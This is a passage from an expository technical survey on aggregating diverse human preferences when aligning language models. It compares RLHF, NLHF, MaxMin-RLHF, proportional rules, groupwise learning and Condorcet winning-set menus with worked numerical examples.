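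In a direct comparison, 71% would choose X over Y. But if nearly all the comparisons are against Z, Y wins 3.6% of the time and X only 3.2%, because Y has a few devoted supporters and X has none. The reward model therefore scores Y above X, and a policy trained on it will move towards Y, which gives less than a sixth as much average satisfaction. If β is 10 and the majority values X at 0.1, a minority of two people in 10,000 is enough to cause the same mistake, and X then gives 500 times as much average satisfaction as Y.

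This example requires comparisons between responses that are very different from the reference model's own. Developers often collect comparisons using a recent version of the model they are training, which should make the mismatch less extreme. Gölz and colleagues leave open how high RLHF's distortion is when the comparisons come from the reference model. Haghtalab has since co-written a follow-up subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner* (2026), so the earlier results are unlikely to settle how well RLHF performs.

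They also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed β, if the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently. They raise this as a concern about LMArena, which ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### What richer data would buy

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous single comparisons are not enough to learn which response has the highest average utility. It then examines how much a developer would need to know about the annotators to identify that response.

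Linking two answers from the same person helps tell the two populations apart. Suppose we could ask each person to choose between B and C twice, with independent answers. In the mild population, a person's two answers would match about 50% of the time. In the divided population, they would match 70% of the time, because the people who want C nearly always choose it.

Real people would remember their first answer, so Shirali and colleagues use pairs of different questions. They train a model to predict a person's two answers jointly, then use it to estimate how much the utility gap between two responses varies across people. A corrected version of direct preference optimisation accounts for this variance. In a small simulation with three types of user, the standard method favoured the responses that the middle type liked best. The corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average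 utility, which were the other two types' favourites.

The correction is an approximation that works best when people don't differ too much. In the divided population, it would give about a quarter of the true variance.

An exact method exists if the developer can get a verdict on each pair from every type of user. It keeps only the unanimous verdicts. If the types are equally common, the odds that a unanimous panel chose y over z are the product of the individual odds:

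exp(β × the sum of the members' utility gaps)

The logarithm of these odds is therefore proportional to the average gap. For the divided population, a panel would have three people who mildly prefer B and one who strongly prefers C. Only about 2% of such panels would be unanimous, but 88% of those would choose C, which has the higher average satisfaction.

Discarding 98% of the data is wasteful, but Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons cannot avoid this when there are more than three types. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which uses all the data but requires more training and storage.

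The unanimity method was tested by training Llama 3 8B on pairs of chatbot replies, with simulated annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A standard reward model matched the ranking by true average utility on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous verdicts matched it on 93.9%. For policies trained without a reward model, using unanimous verdicts raised the match rate from 67.4% to 71.7%. These gains are useful, but the simulation drew new verdicts for each pair until the panel agreed, which would be very expensive with real panels.

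Another option is to ask people to pick the best of three responses, which can help even if each person answers only once. In the earlier population with 1,000 responses, every pair splits evenly. But if people choose among three responses by the natural extension of the Bradley–Terry formula, they pick the special response 38% of the time and each of the other two 31% of the time, which makes the special response easy to find.

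Halpern and colleagues describe more general results of this kind. Best-of-three questions can reveal essentially the whole distribution of utilities, under some assumptions about its structure. Two comparisons per person can do the same if each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. Developers could also easily record response times, which may indicate how strong people's preferences are.

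### How bad is the typical case?

Distortion measures how a method performs on its least favourable population, so a method with lower distortion can still do worse on a particular population. For example, with the hundred annotators, RLHF always chooses A, while the maximal lottery chooses A, B and C with probabilities 1/9, 2/9 and 2/3. The table compares these policies under two sets of utilities that fit the same rankings.

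| Utilities | Always A | Maximal lottery | Best single response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone values their first choice at 1, second at 0.5 and third at 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 (A) |
| The 40 who rank C first value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0; everyone else values their choices at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.49 (C) |

With evenly spaced utilities, RLHF is optimal and the lottery's average satisfaction is a sixth below the maximum. When C's supporters care much more than everyone else, RLHF achieves less than half the lottery's average. Choosing the lottery therefore means accepting a loss in the first case to avoid a larger one in the second, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often preference intensities are this uneven.

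Some evidence suggests that severe cases are not the norm. Shirali and colleagues estimated the utilities of different political groups for the answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer appeared as a rival could change the Borda winner for 136 questions, or 9%. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees both to simulate comparisons and to measure utility directly. NLHF's distortion averaged only 1.28 even in the group it served worst. However, survey answers and coffee ratings are limited evidence about disputes over a chatbot's answers.

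Brodkey and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on how much people disagree. Let R be the average utility if each person received their own favourite response, minus the best average that a single lottery can achieve. If F is the distortion bound, the maximal lottery loses at most (F − 1)R. Suppose that β = 5, personal favourites would give an average of 0.85 and the best single response gives 0.80. The lottery must then deliver at least 0.72, a ratio of 1.11 instead of 2.53. When everybody has the same favourite, it loses nothing. (The paper's main purpose is to extend such guarantees to many groups at once.)

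### Whose unit of utility?

All these results assume that we can add one person's utility to another's. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's, and many economists have avoided such comparisons since.

The model of noisy choice seems to avoid this problem, but only by assuming, as Brodkey and colleagues state explicitly, that everyone has the same β. That amounts to measuring how strongly people prefer an option by how consistently they choose it. A careful person with β = 10 who values B 0.1 above C will choose B 73% of the time, and so will a careless person with β = 2 who values B 0.5 above C. Their choices don't distinguish them, although the careless person's preference is five times as strong. If β ranged from 2 to 8 across the population, the proof for NLHF would guarantee only a factor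 of about 5.3.

The ratio also depends on what counts as zero utility. Adding 0.5 to all of a person's utilities changes none of their choices, but doing so for everyone would turn averages of 0.15 and 0.25 into 0.65 and 0.75, lowering the ratio from 1.67 to 1.15. The difference between the averages would stay the same, and so would the ranking of the two responses. A large distortion therefore means that people lose much of the benefit a response could have given them compared with a worthless one. If even the worst reply a model would realistically give is quite useful, the proportional loss is smaller.

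Average utility is still meaningful despite these problems. A developer can reasonably judge that a wrong answer about medication matters more to the person who needs the medication than a slightly long poem matters to its reader. Majority voting doesn't avoid this comparison, because it gives both people's preferences the same weight.

Someone has to decide whether to use the average, because people's comparisons of responses can't settle that. Shirali and colleagues call this a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. They also prove that weighted averages are essentially the only way to combine utilities that gives the same ranking of responses for every set of utilities consistent with people's choices. If a rule protects whoever is worst off, its ranking can vary, because adding a constant to one person's utilities leaves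 their choices unchanged but can change who is worst off. A developer who wants such a rule must first decide what level of utility counts as zero for each person.

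## Can one policy be fair to minorities as well as majorities?

One policy can be fair to every group if some response is reasonably good for all of them. If no such response exists, the model can choose at random among the responses that different groups prefer, but the satisfaction this can guarantee every group shrinks as the number of groups grows.

### What one lottery can guarantee

Suppose we know each group's utilities and want a lottery that gives every group g an average utility of at least s_g. By the minimax theorem, such a lottery exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the groups, some response y satisfies

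Σ w_g u_g(y) ≥ Σ w_g s_g

where the weights w_g are never negative and add up to 1.

The condition is necessary because a lottery that gives every group its level has a weighted utility of at least Σ w_g s_g, and at least one response in the lottery must do as well as the lottery's average.

A game shows why the condition is sufficient. A developer picks a lottery, a critic picks the weights, and the developer's score is the weighted sum of the amounts by which the groups exceed their levels. If the condition holds, a developer who sees the weights before choosing can always avoid a negative score. By the minimax theorem, a developer who chooses first can also do this, with a single lottery that works against all weights. Some weights count only one group, so under this lottery every group reaches its level.

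For example, suppose response X is worth 1 to group 1 and 0 to group 2, while Y is worth 0 to group 1 and 1 to group 2. If the groups have equal weight, each response is worth 1/2 on average, so no lottery between them can give both groups more than 1/2. A fair coin toss between X and Y gives each group an expected value of exactly 1/2.

If we add a compromise, Z, worth 0.7 to group 1 and 0.6 to group 2, always answering with Z guarantees both groups at least 0.6. Answering with Z 10 times out of 11 and Y otherwise gives each group 7/11, or about 0.64. No lottery can guarantee both groups more. If we weight group 1 by 4/11 and group 2 by 7/11, Y and Z are each worth 7/11 and X is worth only 4/11, so no lottery's weighted average can exceed 7/11.

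In this example, a compromise raises the guarantee only if its values to the two groups add up to more than 1. Both groups would do better on average with the coin toss than with a response worth 0.45 to each. A more lopsided response, worth 0.9 to one group and 0.2 to the other, raises the guarantee to about 0.53.

Compromises matter more when there are many groups. If ten groups each value a different response at 1 and everything else at 0, no lottery over responses can guarantee every group more than 0.1. If we add a response worth 0.6 to everyone, always choosing it guarantees each group 0.6, however many groups there are.

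We can group the hundred annotators by their ranking and suppose that each values their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Policy | Utility of the worst-off group | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0.60 |
| Maximal lottery | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40% | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| A, B and C equally often | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The maximal lottery serves the 35 people who rank the responses A, B, C poorly, because it gives them their last choice two thirds of the time. Giving each of the three responses with equal probability is best for the worst-off group, since every response has an average value of 0.5 across the three largest groups, so no mix can give all three groups more than that. If the model can also give D, the survey of views, and everyone values it at 0.6, always giving D is better for the worst-off group and has the same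 average utility as always giving A.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought this worst-group aim to the training of language models. Their method first sorts the annotators into groups by alternating between guessing who belongs to which group and fitting a reward model to each group. It then trains one policy to do as well as possible for whichever group has the lowest reward:

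maximise over π: min over g of ( E[r_g(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) )

*MPO* (2025) relates this to maximising a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. The weights are chosen to make the result as low as possible, which is the critic's move in the game above.

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with an impossibility result for training with a single reward. Suppose a minority of 10% chooses X over Y 90% of the time, and the other 90% choose X 20% of the time. The pooled rate is 27%, which is 7 percentage points from the majority's rate but 63 from the minority's. A reward model fitted to the pooled data therefore represents the majority much better.

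The theorem compares the policy trained on the pooled reward with a policy trained for one group alone. It gives a minimum for how much that group loses, which is larger when the group is smaller or its preferences are more distinctive. (It applies to a group that disagrees with some other group more than everyone else does.)

By this standard, though, any shared policy, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces, fails at least one group whenever the groups' ideal policies differ. Only a policy that can distinguish between the groups could give each of them its ideal. The theorem shows that pooling disadvantages minorities, but it doesn't rule out a single policy that serves them acceptably.

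The main illustration also involves less conflict than the theory suggests. Chakraborty and colleagues used film reviews, with a majority that wanted positive reviews and a minority that wanted short ones. The model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. But neither group cared much about the trait the other wanted, so the model could have pleased both with short, positive reviews.

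*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also attributes poor service to minorities to the pooled objective, and recommends keeping groups' preferences separate when learning rewards. Its evidence comes from controlled data and fixed groups, and it leaves the behaviour of deployed systems to later work.

Separate reward models work less well when a group is small. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF came close to treating the groups equally only when the minority made up at least about 20% of the population. The method learns each group's reward from that group's comparisons alone, so its reward estimates are least accurate for the smallest groups, which most need protection.

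Mukherjee and colleagues learn a set of shared traits from everyone's comparisons, and use each group's own comparisons only to learn how much that group values each trait. A minority that cares unusually strongly about brevity can then benefit from what the method learns about brevity from the majority's choices. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, the method improved win rates by up to 20% compared with MaxMin-RLHF. If the groups have no traits in common, it reduces to MaxMin-RLHF.

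Even with more accurate rewards, the worst-group aim is open to the objection that it doesn't account for group size. Suppose 99 people value X at 1 and Y at 0, while one person has the opposite values. Always giving X produces an average utility of 0.99. Maximising the lowest utility means giving each response half the time, which reduces the average to 0.50. That might be reasonable if the one person is at risk of serious harm, but it is hard to defend for a question about pizza toppings.

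Maximizing the worst-off group's utility also requires a common zero for utility, which comparisons can't supply. In the example with X and Y, adding 0.5 to all of group 1's utilities would lower X's probability in the lottery that is best for the worst-off group from 50% to 25%. A developer who trains separate reward models makes this kind of decision when choosing how to put them on a common scale.

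It also matters whether the guarantee applies to each prompt or to the average over prompts. MaxMin-RLHF averages over prompts first and then finds the worst-off group. *APPA* (2026) does the same in its evaluation, scoring each group over all the test questions and then reporting the mean and lowest group scores.

Averaging across prompts lets each group give up the prompts it cares less about in exchange for those it cares more about. Suppose getting its preferred answer is worth 1 to group 1 on one prompt and 0.2 on another, and these values are reversed for group 2. A coin toss on each prompt gives both groups an average of 0.3, while giving each group its preferred answer on the prompt it cares more about gives both 0.5. But a good average can hide a policy that always sides against a group on one subject.

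A developer doesn't need to work out the right lottery in advance. In each round of training, they could weight every group by how far its average utility to date is below its target, then choose the response with the highest weighted utility. If the targets satisfy the feasibility condition, the shortfalls shrink towards zero. This is a simple case of David Blackwell's 1956 approachability theorem.

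*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) connects MaxMin-RLHF to this theorem, but warns that the theorem's guarantee does not carry over directly to real models. The theorem assumes that each round finds the exact best response, whereas real training adjusts a neural network approximately, using learned estimates of reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that methods such as MaxMin-RLHF make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but that some of the work connecting them to social choice is still in preprint.

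### Giving each group its share

Proportional fairness gives a larger group more influence without letting it decide every outcome. Suppose 51 people prefer A and 49 prefer B. The maximal lottery always gives A. Maximising the lowest utility gives each response half the time if both groups care equally. A proportional policy gives A 51% of the time and B 49%.

The simplest way to achieve this is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random, with everyone equally likely to be picked, and gives that person's favourite response. For the hundred annotators, it gives A, B and C with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%.

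Nobody can benefit from lying under random dictatorship. If the draw picks someone else, a person's report has no effect, and if it picks them, naming their true favourite is best. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that any rule nobody can manipulate is a lottery over rules that each either depend on one person's ranking or allow only two responses to win. With three or more responses, random dictatorship is the only such rule that treats everyone alike and never chooses a response that everyone considers worse than another.

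The drawback is that random dictatorship uses only first choices. Suppose each of the hundred annotators values their favourite at 1, D at 0.9 and the other two responses at 0. Random dictatorship never selects D, so average utility is only 0.36, and the 20 people who like B best get 0.2 on average. Always answering with D would give everyone 0.9, and D is also the Condorcet winner.

Another option is to choose the lottery that maximises the product of each person's expected utility, known as Nash welfare. When 51 people value only A and 49 value only B, this lottery picks A 51% of the time, just as random dictatorship does. If there is also a compromise worth 0.7 to the 51 and 0.6 to the 49, maximising Nash welfare selects the compromise every time. Both groups are then better off than under the lottery between A and B, and average utility across the 100 people rises from 0.50 to 0.65.

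Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten doesn't change which lottery has the highest Nash welfare, so people need not use the same unit. Each person's utilities still need a meaningful zero, and by Gibbard's theorem, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. *TriAlign* (2026) adds a term based on Nash welfare to its training objective, to stop the policy from favouring majorities or groups that already do well. But the term has one factor per group, so on its own it would give two completely opposed groups equal shares whatever their sizes.

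### Estimating shares from comparisons

Random dictatorship depends on people's first choices, which pairwise preferences don't always reveal. A different hundred people, 45 of whom put C first, could produce the same pairwise results as the hundred annotators.

But Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show that comparisons do limit how many people can have each favourite. Everyone who likes a response best prefers it to every rival, so its share of first choices can't be larger than its worst result:

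u(y) = min over z of P(y ≻ z)

For the hundred annotators, A's worst result is 40%, against C. B's is 20%, against A, and C's is 45%, against B. These worst results are the limits, and Kim and colleagues give each response a probability proportional to its limit. The limits add up to 105%, so we divide each by 1.05.

| Response | True share of first choices | Upper limit from comparisons | Probability in the policy |
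|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 38% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| C | 40% | 45% | 43% |

The true shares must add up to 100%, so each can be at most five points below its limit. The comparisons therefore reveal the shares quite accurately in this case, and every response receives at least 1/1.05, or about 95%, of its true share.

The rule also limits what a group can gain by lying. Kim and colleagues prove that people with the same favourite can't raise its probability above (1 + w)/2, where w is their share of the population. Under their more exact limit, no such group among the hundred annotators could gain more than two percentage points. For example, if the five people who rank the responses A, C, B claimed to prefer B to C, A's probability would rise from 38% to 40%, which is its true share.

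With many responses, the guarantee can become very weak. Suppose there are M responses and every pairwise comparison splits evenly. There is then no basis in the data for favouring any response, so each gets a probability of 1/M. But half the population might rank one response first while the other half ranks it last. That response's proper share would be 1/2, and a probability of 1/M is only 2/M of that share. Kim and colleagues use this example to show that no method based on pairwise preferences can guarantee more than 2/M of a response's proper share for every population. This limit is 20% with ten responses and 0.2% with a thousand.

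Near-copies are a serious problem for this rule. Suppose there are ten versions of C that people are indifferent between. Each version still has an upper limit of 45%, because its worst result is against B. Together the ten versions receive 88% of the probability, and A falls from 38% to 8%. Random dictatorship would still choose A 40% of the time. A developer would need to merge different phrasings of the same answer before using the rule on a language model.

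On the other hand, uncertainty about people's favourites can help a compromise under this rule. Suppose we add D as everyone's second choice. Its worst result is 60%, so the comparisons can't rule out that 60% of people like it best. The policy gives D 37.5% of the time, A and C 25% each, and B 12.5%. Always answering with D might well be better, but random dictatorship would never give D, because it is nobody's first choice.

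No rule can both guarantee every group a positive proportion of its share and always choose a Condorcet winner, because the two requirements conflict in any 51 to 49 split. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts probability towards responses with high limits. At the highest setting, the policy always gives the response whose worst result is best. That response is the Condorcet winner if there is one, and for the hundred annotators it is C.

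One test of this trade-off used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The most proportional version gave every film a probability at least 49% as large as the share of people who ranked it first, and won 60% of comparisons with a film drawn at random. Standard reward training won 78% and NLHF won 77%, but both gave zero probability to some films that people had ranked first.

Results with a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, varied widely between tasks. When asked about favourite colours, the model gave at least one colour only 9% of its proper share, though with direct preference optimisation it gave at least one colour almost none. With general instructions and groups who wanted different writing styles, the figure was 50%, compared with 38% for direct preference optimisation. With groups who wanted different levels of expertise, it was 14%, compared with 13%. In the last two tests, another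 language model judged which group each answer suited, so the small differences are hard to interpret.

### Can a different game produce proportional shares?

NLHF trains a policy towards the equilibrium of a game whose payoff is the pairwise preference P(y ≻ z). A different payoff might make the equilibrium proportional. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study this by replacing the payoff with Ψ(P(y ≻ z)), where Ψ can be almost any function, and assuming that no two responses tie.

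The equilibrium always chooses a Condorcet winner, if there is one, exactly when

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t > 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2

The payoff must distinguish winning from losing, but it need not increase with the size of the win. Developers' preference models are never exact, but the training target will still be the Condorcet winner as long as the preference model predicts the right winner in every pair and treats a response as tied with itself.

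Staying inside the Smith set requires more. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the equilibrium never uses a response from outside the set exactly when the condition above holds and also

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2)

This makes the game symmetric, so one player's gain from a comparison is the other's loss. Shi and colleagues point out that some preference models in use don't guarantee this symmetry, because their estimates of P(y ≻ z) and P(z ≻ y) may not add up to 1.

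Many payoffs meet both conditions, and they can produce very different lotteries. For the hundred annotators, each response's probability is proportional to the payoff for winning the majority vote between the other two responses.

| Payoff for winning a share t of the comparisons | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| t, as in NLHF | 11% | 22% | 67% |
| Log-odds of t | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| The same amount for any majority | 33% | 33% | 33% |

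(The payoff in the last row jumps at 1/2, but Shi and colleagues show that it also stays inside the Smith set.)

We could design a payoff that produces the proportional lottery of 40%, 20% and 40%, but it would have to reward a win with 55% or 80% of the votes twice as much as a win with 60%. This odd payoff would give the wrong shares for most other populations. It is harder to know whether one payoff can work for all populations.

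One candidate for a fair policy gives each response y a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), where r(y) is the response's reward. In a Luce population, these probabilities equal the shares of people who rank each response first, so the policy is equivalent to random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives their favorite response. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee this policy as the unique equilibrium of game-theoretic alignment, even if every population fits the Bradley–Terry model.

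Such a population has a Condorcet winner unless its best responses tie. A payoff that always selects the Condorcet winner will therefore miss the target, but the theorem also covers other payoffs. It assumes that the payoff for y against z is a smooth function f(x) of the ratio x between their target probabilities, and a constant C when both players give the same response. The same f and C must work for any number of responses, and the target must be the only equilibrium.

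If the target is the only equilibrium and gives every response some probability, it must earn the same average payoff against every response. Shi and colleagues shift a tiny amount of target probability from one response to another and require this equality to survive. That leaves only functions of the form

f(x) = a + b log x + c/x

With n responses, the target's average payoff against z is then a constant plus

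−b log π*(z) + (C − a + c(n − 1)) π*(z)

This can be the same for every z and every target only if b = 0 and C − a + c(n − 1) = 0. The same numbers must work for every n, so c = 0 and a = C. The payoff is then always C, which makes every policy an equilibrium.

A payoff that depends on n, the number of possible responses, can avoid this result. In one such game, the first player gives response y and the rival gives z. The first player's payoff is n − 1 if the responses match and −π*(z)/π*(y) otherwise. For the 51 to 49 split, the first player gains 1 for a match, loses 0.96 for giving A against B, and loses 1.04 for giving B against A. Giving A 51% of the time therefore has an average payoff of exactly zero against either response. But a language model has an enormous and unknown number of possible responses, so a developer can't calculate the payoff for a match.

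The theorem rules out only one way of reaching proportional shares. Shi and colleagues mention that a modified form of RLHF reaches the target for Bradley–Terry preferences. Kim and colleagues' rule also falls outside the theorem, because it calculates probabilities from the comparisons without solving for the equilibrium of such a game.

### Does moral disagreement make a shared policy impossible?

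In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that no single policy can be morally aligned with everyone. Their main argument treats each response as either acceptable or unacceptable to each group. A policy is aligned with everyone only if every response it might give is acceptable to every group, so even a 1% chance of an unacceptable response counts as failure.

This standard is much stricter than giving each group a good average or a proportional share. It makes sense for responses that a group considers seriously wrong, since a Muslim user who finds a reply blasphemous may not care that it was unlikely. Under this standard, a lottery satisfies a group only if every response it could pick does, so it can't help settle a conflict.

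The conference abstract of *Mission Impossible* claims that in such conflicts "no non-degenerate single policy can satisfy all groups simultaneously". But the formal assumptions don't imply this. They require only that two groups disagree about some response. Suppose one group accepts X and Z, and the other accepts Y and Z. They disagree about X and Y, but a policy that always gives Z satisfies both. The conclusion follows only if no response is acceptable to everyone.

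Habib and colleagues also try to exclude empty refusals, but their formal condition requires only that at least one group accept each response the model gives, so a refusal that every group accepts would meet it.

Habib and colleagues then consider N groups that each accept only their own favourite response. They conclude that the welfare-maximising policy gives each favourite with probability 1/N and so fails everyone. That policy does fail everyone by the strict standard, but always choosing one group's favourite would satisfy that group and fail the rest. If welfare means the average chance that a group receives an acceptable response, and the groups are the same size, every lottery over the favourites has welfare 1/N. Habib and colleagues cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem here, but it is about manipulation and doesn't imply equal probabilities.

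A relaxed version of their argument gives every response a moral value between 0 and 1 for each group, and requires the policy's average value to reach a threshold. This is the same standard as in the feasibility condition, with the thresholds as the levels s_g. Habib and colleagues assume that each group values its own favourite at 1 and everything else at a low number ε. If the lowest threshold is t, equal probabilities fail every group once

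N > (1 − ε)/(t − ε)

For example, with ε = 0.2 and t = 0.5, equal probabilities fail once there are three groups, because each group's average is only 0.47. The feasibility condition shows that no other lottery can satisfy all three groups either, since every favourite is worth 0.47 with equal weights.

The calculation is correct, but the assumption excludes compromises. If there were also a response that every group valued at 0.6, one policy could satisfy all of them, however many groups there were. Habib and colleagues also claim that universal alignment is impossible even if only one group has such sharp preferences. But the model could give that group's favourite response, which would satisfy everyone if the other groups valued it highly enough.

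Their argument shows that a shared policy is impossible when no response falls within everyone's moral limits. How often that happens is an empirical question. Pairwise comparisons are poor evidence about it, because someone who prefers X to Y may find both acceptable or neither. Habib and colleagues recommend asking people which of several responses they would accept, which would show whether every group would accept a proposed compromise.

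## What is gained if people may receive different answers?

A policy that adapts to the user can satisfy two groups that want opposite answers, while a lottery common to both must disappoint at least one of them. Suppose again that half the users get a utility of 1 from response X and 0 from Y, and the other half get the reverse. Every common lottery over the two responses then has an average utility of 1/2. As Brodkey and colleagues point out, a policy that gives each user their favourite has an average utility of 1. A single trained model can follow this policy if the input shows which type of user is asking. This doesn't contradict the earlier limits on average utility and fairness, which apply only to lotteries that are the same for everyone.

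The model can tailor its answers without using a user's whole ranking. Suppose it can use only whether each of the hundred annotators puts C first. It can give C to the 40 who do. Among the other 60, A beats both B and C by 40 to 20, and B beats C by 55 to 5, so this group has no cycle and A is its Condorcet winner. The table assumes that people value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0.

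| What the model knows about the user | Best policy | Average utility | People who get their last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A for everyone | 0.60 | 20 |
| Whether they put C first | C for 40 people, A for 60 | 0.80 | 20 |
| Their first choice | A for 40 people, B for 20, C for 40 | 1.00 | 0 |

Giving the model one fact about each person removes the cycle and raises the average by a third. But the 20 people who want B gain nothing, so the benefit depends on which groups the model can tell apart.

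### One policy for overlapping groups

A developer can run NLHF separately for each group if every user belongs to exactly one, but real groups overlap. One person may be over 45, work from home and have children, yet the model can use only one lottery to answer them. Treating every combination as a separate group soon becomes impractical, because 20 groups can form about a million combinations, most of which have few or no annotators.

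In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues introduced Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which trains one policy for all the groups from a single comparison per person. The method stores a lottery and a weight for each group. A user's policy is the weighted average of the lotteries of all the groups they belong to. Each comparison then changes those groups in two ways:

- Each group's lottery shifts towards the response that the user chose and away from the one they rejected.
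- A group's weight rises if its lottery would have done better than the user's current policy in that comparison, and falls if it would have done worse.

For example, suppose a user belongs to two groups with equal weights. The first group's lottery gives X 70% of the time and the second's 30%, so the user's policy gives X and Y equally often. The user compares the two responses and chooses X. With step sizes of 0.5, the first lottery moves to 79% X and the second to 41%. The first group's weight rises by 10% and the second's falls by 10%. The next user with the same memberships gets X 62% of the time.

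The total weight stays almost constant because when one group gains weight, others lose it. If a group's own lottery kept outperforming the policy among the group's members, the group's weight would grow exponentially, which a bounded total doesn't allow. The policy must therefore do nearly as well in each group as that group's own lottery. Each group's lottery does nearly as well as any fixed lottery, for the same reason that self-play has low regret. As in self-play, the guarantee covers the average of the policies from all rounds.

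So for every group at once, no fixed lottery beats the policy by more than a sampling error, on average over the group's members. The welfare argument for maximal lotteries therefore applies within each group. With β = 5 and enough data, every group gets at least 39% of the best average utility that any single lottery could give it, whereas NLHF guarantees this only for the population as a whole. The stronger guarantee for people who share a favourite response also applies within each group.

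A guarantee for each of several overlapping groups doesn't automatically hold for the whole population. Suppose three equally common kinds of user all value A at 1 and B at 0. One group contains the first and second kinds, and another contains the second and third. A policy that gives A only to the second kind has an average utility of 1/2 in each group but only 1/3 in the whole population, because both groups include the second kind. A developer can prevent this by listing the whole population as one of the groups.

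The sampling error for a group that makes up a share p of the population is at most

8√(RH / Tp) + 8RH / Tp

where T is the number of comparisons and R is one less than the number of responses, if the developer chooses informative pairs to compare. H grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups costs little. But small groups are expensive. With four responses, six groups and 95% confidence, it could take about 1.35 million comparisons to ensure that no rival wins more than 55% of the time in a group with 14% of the population. That is for one prompt. Training may well need far fewer comparisons than the proof requires, but the proof can't show that it does.

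### A test with coffee

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on the coffee ratings mentioned earlier, which came from 3,369 people. The six groups were everybody, people over 45, women, people with low or moderate coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home.

Distortion is the average utility of a group's best single lottery divided by the average utility of the policy. In the group that each policy served worst, distortion averaged 1.08 for GLHF and 1.28 for NLHF. When Brodkey and colleagues simulated people who sometimes chose the coffee they liked less (β = 4), the figures were 1.09 and 1.27.

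This improves fairness between groups, but a lottery that ignored the data and chose each of the four coffees a quarter of the time scored 1.12. The lottery therefore achieved most of GLHF's advantage over NLHF in the worst-served group without any training. NLHF did badly in that group because it followed the majority's taste, which helped the population on average but hurt several smaller groups. For the population as a whole, the ratio was 0.99 for GLHF and 1.01 for NLHF.

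The rules of the test also limited how much the methods could differ, because every lottery had to stay near the uniform one. No policy could give any one coffee more than about 73% of the time. The main result assumes that people always choose the coffee they rated higher. The theory guarantees nothing under that assumption, so the good result is purely empirical.

The choice of groups is a bigger concern. Brodkey and colleagues picked them by judgement after exploring the data, and three of the five subgroups had preferences that ran against the overall pattern, which makes them the groups that a common lottery serves worst. Brodkey and colleagues call the study exploratory, and it can reasonably be read as showing what GLHF can do when the groups are informative.

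In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 characters who differed in traits such as education and preferred style. The ratios in the worst-served group were 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for NLHF and 1.74 for the uniform lottery, which did badly partly because two of the six answers were wrong. The groups were based on the same traits as the characters, so the model had unusually good information about each simulated user.

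### Letting people choose from a menu

A model that knows nothing about the user can still give people different answers by offering a menu of responses and letting each person choose. A menu is a Condorcet winning set if, for every response outside it, less than half of the population prefers that response to everything on the menu.

For the hundred annotators, the menu of A and C qualifies because B is the only response left out, and only the 20 people who rank it first prefer it to both A and C. The other 80 have their favourite on the menu. Any two of the three responses would qualify, but each of the other two menus leaves out the favourite of 40 people.

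Two responses aren't always enough. Elkind, Lang and Saffidine, who introduced Condorcet winning sets in 2011, later proved this by nesting one cycle inside another. Suppose there are 15 responses in three families of five: X, Y and Z. A third of people rank the families X, Y, Z; a third rank them Y, Z, X; and a third rank them Z, X, Y. Within each family, the five responses also form a circle, and a fifth of the people start from each point on it. There are two kinds of menu to check:

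- If both responses come from the same family, two thirds of people prefer everything in another family to both of them.
- If they come from different families, two thirds of people rank one of those families higher. Within that family, four fifths of them prefer the response just before the chosen one in the circle, so 8/15 of the population (53%) prefers that response to both.

A menu with one response from each family works, because only 4/15 of the population (27%) prefers any outside response to all three.

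Elkind and colleagues also showed that the size of the menu needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of responses. This works because some response always beats at least half of the others, so we can put it on the menu, remove everything it beats, and repeat with what remains. Ten rounds are enough for a thousand responses. They conjectured that a menu of three responses is always enough.

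Work by Jiang, Munagala and Wang in 2020 implied that 32 responses always suffice. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) lowered the best proven number to six, and *A Few Good Choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) lowered it to five.

### Why five responses are enough

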